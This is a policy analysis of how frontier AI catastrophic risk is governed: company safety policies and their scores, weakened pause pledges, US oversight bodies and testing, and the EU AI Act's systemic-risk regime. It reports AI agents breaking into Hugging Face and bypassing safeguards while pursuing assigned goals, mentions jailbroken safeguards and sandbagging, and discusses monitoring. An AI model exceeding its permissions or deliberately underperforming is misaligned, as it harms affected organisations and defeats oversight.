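1. The developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 annual chance that its model causes a major blackout.
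2. If the model breaks into the mock network in more than 10% of attempts, the safeguards must stop 99.9% of the attacks that testers try.
3. If the safeguards stop only 95%, the developer pauses development or deployment until they improve.

These figures are invented, and a real developer would have to show why 99.9% was enough to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000, which is the hardest part. But an outsider could at least see which figure was wrong, or notice if the company later changed 99.9% to 95%.

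### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues turned this framework into 65 criteria and scored the twelve published policies on each one. Scores ranged from 0% for a topic the company never mentioned to 100% for exemplary treatment, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. The table gives the results for eight companies.

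| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
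| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The bottom row describes a hypothetical company that used the best existing answer for every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer in detail.

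Analysing risks is harder, and even the imaginary company would score only 39% on it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. None published the probability or severity of the disasters it had considered.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding. SaferAI designed it, drawing on industries with decades of practice, so a company with a good but different system might score badly. SaferAI also helped to write G42's policy, which came third. The authors disclose this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

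A more serious limitation is that the scores measure what companies publish rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little may score lower than a careless one that ignores its own promises. xAI promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. An earlier draft of its policy had set specific thresholds for hacking ability, which Grok 4 exceeded. The final policy, published a month after the model, omitted those thresholds.

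Tests of the models' safeguards give some support to the scores for written policies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the two highest policy scores. Four models are too few to prove much, and a company that spends heavily on safety may do better on both measures. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the policies are only public relations.

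More recent ratings are not much higher. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven experts graded nine companies, and on safety policies they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had no published policy. Mistral, one of these four, came last overall and replied that the index did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, which may justify a different kind of policy but does not justify having none.

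### Dangers that are not on the list

Every policy starts from a list of dangers, and the list may be incomplete. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer consider this a basic flaw. They wrote the essay for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series but speak only for themselves.

AI development has been compared to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, tries to get better at detecting them, and allows for the ones they still can't find. In their safety policies, most developers attempt the first task and some touch on the second, but almost none deal with the third. A company that lists known dangers and guards only against those implies that everything else is safe enough to ignore.

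In its policy at the time, Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that no danger outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. But in the same document it left out persuasion because it did not yet understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues do credit Anthropic with recognising that its tests might miss some of a model's abilities.

Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk of their work, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would halt. One objection is that critics would attack any number an AI company published. Collman and colleagues answer that a large part of the reason to publish the number is to expose it to criticism.

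The Frontier Model Forum, however, points out that companies can add new risks to their policies as they learn more, and that several have revised their policies. Some also look for emerging dangers by studying how people use their models. The Forum also says that any numerical estimate of risk would depend heavily on expert opinion. A nuclear engineer can consult records of how often a valve fails, but no one has comparable records for AI catastrophes.

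The Forum is right that a precise figure would be misleading. An estimate for unknown dangers would be especially easy for a company to adjust until it justified the next release. But the Forum's reply is weaker on the search for new dangers, because companies have hardly committed to it. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve policies scored above 10% for finding risks outside the known categories. A developer could promise to pay outside experts to look for such risks, and to publish their findings, without estimating any probabilities.

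### The pledge to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development of any model that needed stronger safeguards than it could provide. Collman and colleagues noticed that an earlier revision had removed a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. The third version, published in February 2026, no longer promised that Anthropic would pause on its own. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company would consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors.

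Other developers besides Anthropic also weakened their commitments. The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped its own pause commitments, Meta had retreated from its commitments, and OpenAI had given itself room to relax its requirements if competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

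A reasonable argument for making a pause conditional is that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, less careful companies may produce the same dangerous models. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that fixed safety standards can put a developer at a disadvantage when its rivals accept weaker ones.

The Forum also describes the drawback, which it calls "risk creep". Suppose each developer will release a model as long as it raises the existing risk of catastrophe by no more than 10%. If that risk starts at 1 in 10,000 a year, twenty releases that each add the full 10% raise it to about 1 in 1,500. Every company has followed its own rule, and each can point out that its model made little difference.

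A detailed safety policy can earn a good grade even if it has lost its most important promise. Anthropic's grade for its policy rose from a C+ in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a B- in July, after the company had weakened the pledge. Reviewers liked the policy's detail and its provision for outside review, although one said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

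SB 53 fines developers that break their own plans, but it may not prevent this kind of retreat. A developer can keep its most ambitious promises out of the document it writes for the law, and a company worried about fines has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law and the European code, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains its main internal policy. OpenAI says that the two may define catastrophic risk differently and that only the legal document depends on compute thresholds. Anthropic has also published a separate compliance document, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its main policy. They add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

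### A break-in before any release

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, testing all of these arrangements. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* cites the breach as a case of advanced models breaking rules or bypassing safeguards while pursuing their assigned goals.

The incident fits Collman and colleagues' complaint that companies put too much trust in their safeguards, since OpenAI overestimated how well it could contain the models. It was not one of the unknown risks that also worry them, because every major developer already listed hacking as a danger.

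Rules about how customers use AI did not apply to the incident. NIST's framework applied in principle because it covers testing and incident response, but OpenAI was free to ignore it.

OpenAI's policy had a gap here. Its rule for High models restricts release, but these models were still being tested. Its stricter rule covers development, but only for Critical models, and OpenAI did not designate a model as Critical until September. The Future of Life Institute described a similar weakness in the same month as the break-in. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished some of their work only after its staff had been using a model widely for some time.

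SB 53 came closer, since it requires large developers' plans to cover models they use internally. But it is not clear that testing a model counts as using it, and the break-in probably did not qualify as a reportable loss of control because of the law's injury requirement.

The instruments aimed at developers were the right kind for this incident, but those in force did little to prevent it. A rule for this situation would have to apply from the first time a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability. It would require the developer to show that the test was safe, just as a laboratory has to secure a virus before studying it.

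OpenAI has since moved in that direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use in which models have access to tools. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. These are substantial improvements that directly address the period the old policy neglected. But the company says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group, which is the sort of wording that Stelling and colleagues marked down.

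### OpenAI holds back a model

The break-in also led OpenAI to reconsider its policy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising its *Preparedness Framework* as its next model, GPT-6 Astra, approached the Critical threshold for hacking. New monitoring added about 20% to the company's computing costs.

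On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold. This did not rule out a release, but the policy required stronger safeguards, including during development. OpenAI described the protections it would use when it released the model.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also stopped training its most capable models in September, a halt that lasted 11 days according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

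OpenAI defined the Critical threshold in advance, said publicly when a model crossed it, and then delayed a product while its competitors continued to release theirs. This is the best evidence so far that a developer will slow down to its own disadvantage, and it suggests that safety policies can affect business decisions.

The decisions are weaker evidence that the policies are reliable. OpenAI paused and held back a model after an embarrassing failure, at a time of unusual public attention, and it might have done so without a written policy. It also decided for itself whether Astra was Critical and whether the safeguards were good enough, while it was rewriting the rules. California's law does not require an outside auditor to check any of those judgements. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule, people outside the company might never have learned that it had fallen short of the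 company's own standards.

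## Which public body should oversee catastrophic risk?

OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold and that GPT-6.1 Astra was not ready for release. Legislators who want an outside body to make or check such decisions have four options. They can rely on the agencies that already regulate electricity, medicine and trade, or fund a specialist institute to test models without giving it power over their release. They can also create a new regulator, or license and supervise private verifiers.

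The table applies each option to the developer whose model can break into an electricity company's controls.

| Body | Example | Who tests the model before release? | Who can stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators | The agencies that oversee power companies | Probably nobody | Nobody, unless an existing power happens to fit |
| Specialist testing institute | The UK AI Security Institute; CAISSI in the US | The institute, if the developer agrees | Nobody |
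| New regulator | Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | The regulator, or testers it accepts | The regulator |
| Licensed private verifiers | The FRONTIER Act's IVOs | A verifier the developer hires | The Secretary of Commerce, if the danger is imminent |

### Regulators that already exist

The Trump administration prefers existing agencies to a new AI regulator. Its National AI Policy Framework of March 2026 sets out that position but imposes no duties. The National Law Review describes the framework as a four-page document of recommendations for legislation.

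The case for this approach is that agencies know their own industries. An electricity regulator knows which controls could black out a city, and it may be able to order utilities to repair them. Other agencies can apply general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices companies' claims about AI, including safety claims, so a developer that lied about its hacking tests could face an FTC case. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. But agencies can mostly use these general laws only after somebody has broken them, by which time a blackout could already have happened.

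An unreleased general-purpose model also doesn't belong to any sector. The electricity regulator has authority over the company whose network would fail, but not over the model's developer. A health regulator might worry about the same model's knowledge of pathogens but would also lack authority over the developer. Each agency could reasonably assume that another was overseeing the model.

The government did find a suitable existing power in June 2026. After concerns that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it used an export-control directive to make Anthropic suspend access for foreign nationals. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at the American firm Cravath, reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone on 12 June.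 More than 100 approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, although limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

The episode shows that officials can stop a model quickly without a new agency. But restricting foreigners' access is a poor way to control a dangerous model. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using both models while a hospital in Canada lost them. It was also unclear who was responsible for oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Mythos, though he does not directly oversee AI testing.

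### Institutes that test models

Britain and the United States both created AI safety institutes in 2023. The British one, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statute of its own and tests models by agreement with their developers. The American one, part of NIST, is in much the same legal position. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. It later signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the earlier ones to match the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

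A developer can refuse to sign a testing agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, points out that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements did not cover every frontier company or make the testing transparent to the public.

Both institutes have changed their names and narrowed their remits. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the American institute into CAISI. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations"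 in the name of national security.

The American institute, now called CAISSI, still works on catastrophic risk. NIST's web page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording suits hacking, which testers can watch a model do, better than loss of control, which testers hope to find before anyone can demonstrate it. CAISSI also has to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is awkward for a body that other countries might want to trust as a neutral tester.

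The models CAISI assessed in 2026 included GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June with weights that anyone could download. A sector regulator would have had nothing to inspect, because no American company had built the model and it was not designed for any one industry. To test it, specialists needed only the weights, enough computing power and the right skills.

The skill is harder to find than it may seem. Suppose an institute gives our hacking model 50 attempts at the mock electricity network with the developer's safeguards on, then 50 more with them off. The model breaks in once with them on and 15 times with them off. The institute would learn that the model is dangerous and that the safeguards prevent most of the break-ins, so a thief who stole the weights and removed the safeguards would have a serious weapon. An official who read only the developer's report on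 the finished product might see the one break-in in 50 attempts and not learn how dangerous the model is without safeguards.

A model that fails all 50 attempts to break into a system during testing could still have a true success rate as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 2%, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.98^100). Testers have to know how many attempts are enough and how to recognise sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Electricity and medical regulators have had little reason to hire people with this knowledge.

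### A small centre close to the White House

A testing institute without a secure legal position can lose its staff, money or independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, described all three losses at CAISSI. Its director was hired in April and fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

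Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being close to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. More money would help, since CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

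In August, Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed. The centre still publishes guidance, including its October practices for incidents during training and its November draft on measuring uplift. This guidance helps developers design tests, but an electricity company can't learn from it whether a model released last week can break into the company's network.

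A statute would give the centre more protection. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Obernolte to establish it in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on hiring technical experts.

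Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response to the 2025 conversion, said the challenge for lawmakers was to give CAISI enough resources and authority. The authority matters as much as the money, because a developer could still refuse to share its model with a permanent institute that had $100 million.

In November 2026 New York Governor Hochul announced a state research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from a $500 million public-private partnership. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The RAISE Act will bring it more documents from January 2027, but no access to unreleased models. CAISSI, by contrast, has agreements with the leading developers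 but very little money.

### Thirty days with a new model

The White House has its own plan for examining models early, set out in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

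Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which officials and the developer choose together. The aim is to let organisations such as utilities use the model to strengthen their defences before others can use it to attack them. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

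This could work well for the hacking model. The NSA employs some of the world's most skilled hackers and has classified knowledge of what hostile states can already do, which an ordinary safety institute may not have. Even a few weeks' notice would let an electricity company fix some of its software. Slaughter and May report that an earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after industry objected.

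The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the danger. The criteria already look narrow, because the benchmark measures only hacking. A model that could coach an amateur through making a pathogen would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking. CAISI's remit already included biosecurity, but the order never mentions it. CAISI's parent, NIST, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies must consult.

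Secrecy makes the reviews harder to judge. Classifying a hacking benchmark makes sense because publishing it would show attackers which skills to look for, but that reason does not apply to the rules for taking part. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the voluntary framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a developer has agreed to or what happens when a review goes badly.

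### The White House Accord

By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The president responded with another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls and audits. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

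The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking in "unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. These commitments directly address the Hugging Face breach but do less about misuse, because a model that finds software flaws for a criminal may be working as its designers intended.

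The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies' compliance. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that such commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A victim's lawyer might therefore cite the accord in a negligence case, as they might cite NIST's framework, but only after the harm has occurred.

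On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report directly to the president and his chief of staff. In June it was hard to tell which official was responsible for dealing with a dangerous model, and the force could fix that. But Trump told it to keep America ahead in AI, and its members may be reluctant to tell the country's leading developers to stop.

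### A regulator that can refuse

In May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, the administration had considered going much further and requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, publicly compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, prefers mandatory government review to a voluntary system.

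Two leading developers published their own proposals in June. Anthropic's is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI's would require a CAISI evaluation for the most capable models, but the developer would still decide whether to release them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

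*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's proposal line by line. Khan's criticism of the deadline is hard to answer. Suppose CAISI has the staff to test six models in a quarter and developers submit ten. Four could go on sale untested, and one of them might be the hacking model. Khan suggests giving an overworked evaluator a limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead automatically. Publicity and lawsuits would still pressure a developer that ignored a bad result, but as she points out, neither can undo a catastrophe.

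A regulator with the power to refuse would not have this weakness. It could demand access to every covered model, and it would be clear which agency was in charge. But a nervous official might hold up a useful model for months, since people blame regulators more for a disaster than for a delay. The regulator would also have to hire from the companies it regulates, because few other people have the necessary experience, and it could not match the salaries those companies pay. Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between the regulator and the companies.

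The FRONTIER Act would create a new regulator within an existing department, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the Under Secretary would lack the power, proposed by Anthropic, to refuse a release.

### Measurements that do not exist yet

Khan's main objection, which applies to nearly any body legislators might choose, is that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. She argues that even the tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are unsettled. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop the missing methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

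Letting AI companies help write the tests would give them great influence, because whoever designs a test decides what counts as dangerous. If developers helped write a hacking test, they could choose a mock network that made none of their models look alarming, or made all of them look equally alarming, depending on which result suited them. Congress could pass a strict, neutral law and still end up with standards the industry had chosen.

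Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' help, since they employ most of the experts. She proposes publishing the methods, having independent researchers check them, and leaving the final wording to the public body. She also warns against displacing state laws before the federal system works. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

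This is a strong argument against writing pass marks for loss of control into a statute now, but a weaker one against mandatory testing for hacking, where a model either reaches the power company's controls or does not. The existing tests are imperfect, but a regulator could require developers to submit their models for those tests while researchers work on the others. Waiting for every measurement to mature would leave the decisions with the developers in the meantime.

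### Hiring the testers privately

Obernolte, Trahan and the nonprofit Fathom favour licensed private verifiers, such as the FRONTIER Act's IVOs. Private bodies can update their tests quickly and pay higher salaries than the government.

The main weakness of IVOs is that developers choose their own, and most outside testing already has this problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators so that they can be more independent.

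Khan asks whether a private market is necessary. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many products for officials to examine. But there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers might manage the work themselves. They would also have easier access to classified information about weapons and hacking. She concedes that the workload could grow as companies produce more versions and use more models internally, and that a mix of public and private testing might then make sense.

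Her argument depends on the budget. CAISSI's $10 million comes to $2 million for each of the five developers, which would not pay for many experts at industry salaries. The $100 million Obernolte proposed would come to $20 million each. Congress could reasonably choose private verifiers because it is unwilling to pay for public ones, but it would still have to pay for enough officials to notice when a verifier was too lenient.

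### Congress after the midterms

The new Congress will have to decide which of its committees is responsible for AI. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the members want the caucus to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong. A caucus can advise other legislators, but it cannot set a regulator's budget or compel a developer to testify.

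A select committee could have a broader role. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled one out. By November, it faced opposition from some of the members due to lead existing committees, who did not want to lose part of their work to a new one. Senator Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the Senate Democrats' leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he wants one.

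## What happens when one law covers both kinds of risk?

The European Union, South Korea and China each cover ordinary and catastrophic AI risks in a single document. The EU's AI Act is the most developed of the three and the only one with heavy fines.

Most of the AI Act regulates particular uses of AI. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and treats a longer list of uses as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. Lighter rules require companies to disclose deepfakes and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Chapter V instead covers general-purpose models, whatever they are used for, and places extra duties on the developers of models that pose systemic risk.

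Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool built on a frontier model. The rules on uses cover the tool, and Chapter V covers the model.

| | Rules on high-risk uses | Rules on models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | What the system is for | The model's capabilities or training compute |
| Who has the main duties | The company that supplies the system | The model's developer |
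| Who enforces them | National authorities, for most systems | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start of duties | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

Every developer of a general-purpose model must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers have stricter duties if their model poses systemic risk, and the Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can reach that status.

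One way to qualify is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. Officials can establish this with benchmarks, or presume it for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would qualify on compute alone.

The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks begin when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. A developer that reserves chips on 1 March for a run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations already knows that its model will meet the condition, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March even if training lasts until August. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* shows that lawmakers, like Heim and Koessler, were relying on developers to plan their compute in advance.

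When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception whose specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. This might succeed for a very large model trained almost entirely on harmless text, such as greeting cards, but it would fail for our hacking model. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

The other way is for the Commission to designate a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, even if the model is below the compute threshold. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a less advanced model may still pose systemic risk because of its reach or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months,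 but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

### Which harms are systemic?

The Act's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, is much broader than the American definitions of catastrophic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

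The definition sets no threshold in deaths or money. It clearly covers catastrophes. The Commission's questions and answers mention chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* adds major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, so a blackout in a large city would count. But the same passages mention discrimination and disinformation at scale, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal content.

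In the earlier example of thousands of swindlers using chatbots, SB 53 would count each theft separately. European officials could add the thefts together and treat the fraud as a systemic risk, but they would have to show that the risk was specific to the most capable models. That would be difficult if a cheap model from two years earlier wrote equally convincing letters.

That condition could also make the law harder to apply to catastrophic risk. Once many cheaper models can break into a power grid, a developer might argue that the danger is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities. A court might well reject this argument, since the grid would be in more danger than before, but the wording gives the developer some support.

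A single law can address discrimination both in individual products and in the models they are built on. The rules on high-risk uses cover a biased hiring tool at one company. If ten thousand employers use tools built on the same biased model, the bias may also be a systemic risk, which the model's developer would have to assess and reduce. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that developers must also supply information and documentation to the companies that build on their models. The maker of the hiring tool can therefore learn something about the model before taking responsibility for the finished product. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates a similar link with discrimination law.

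### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

*Article 55* requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

These duties are nearly as general as NIST's outcomes. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 bind developers either way. A developer that neither signs the Code nor follows a European standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the wording reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal.

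Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compared the Code with Chinese and American rules. They describe four risks to which the Code gives special attention:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of human behaviour.

The Act includes discrimination in its explanation of systemic risk, but discrimination is not one of these four risks, and the choice of risks is still disputed. For frontier model developers, the Code's chapter is much closer to a law on catastrophic risk than the Act's definition suggests.

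A developer that signs the Code must write a safety and security framework before it puts the model on the market, and must define risk tiers in it by measurable capabilities. For our developer, one tier might be a model that finds single flaws in the mock electricity network, and the next a model that reaches the controls without help. At least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has, and the developer must estimate when it might build a model that exceeds the highest tier. An electricity company could use this forecast far more easily than a test report published on release day, but the Code does not require the developer to send the company a forecast.

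The developer also sets trigger points for lighter tests between the full evaluations, such as an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. It has two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under these rules, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have to be reported within five days, whereas SB 53 probably did not require a report.

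The plan is the kind of frontier safety policy that leading developers already had. The main difference from California is that the regulator is stronger. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's powers include demanding documents, getting access to a model to evaluate it, and ordering corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

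Chapter V looks like a dedicated frontier regime inside a general law, because it has its own test for coverage, its own code of practice and, for the most part, its own enforcer. It is linked to the rest of the Act mainly by the definition of systemic risk and by the documents that a model's developer gives to companies building on the model.

### One half waits while the other begins

The two halves of the Act are taking effect at different times. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate them, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start that same month, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before 2 August and postponed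 them.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the original plan, which made the length of the delay depend on whether technical standards were ready. The final law instead sets fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

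The delay may last longer for some systems than those dates suggest. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the new rules only if its design later changes significantly. If the software company launches its hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, private employers could apparently use it for years without the company having to meet the high-risk requirements. As preparations for the new date continue, the Commission is taking comments until January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems will have to complete (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

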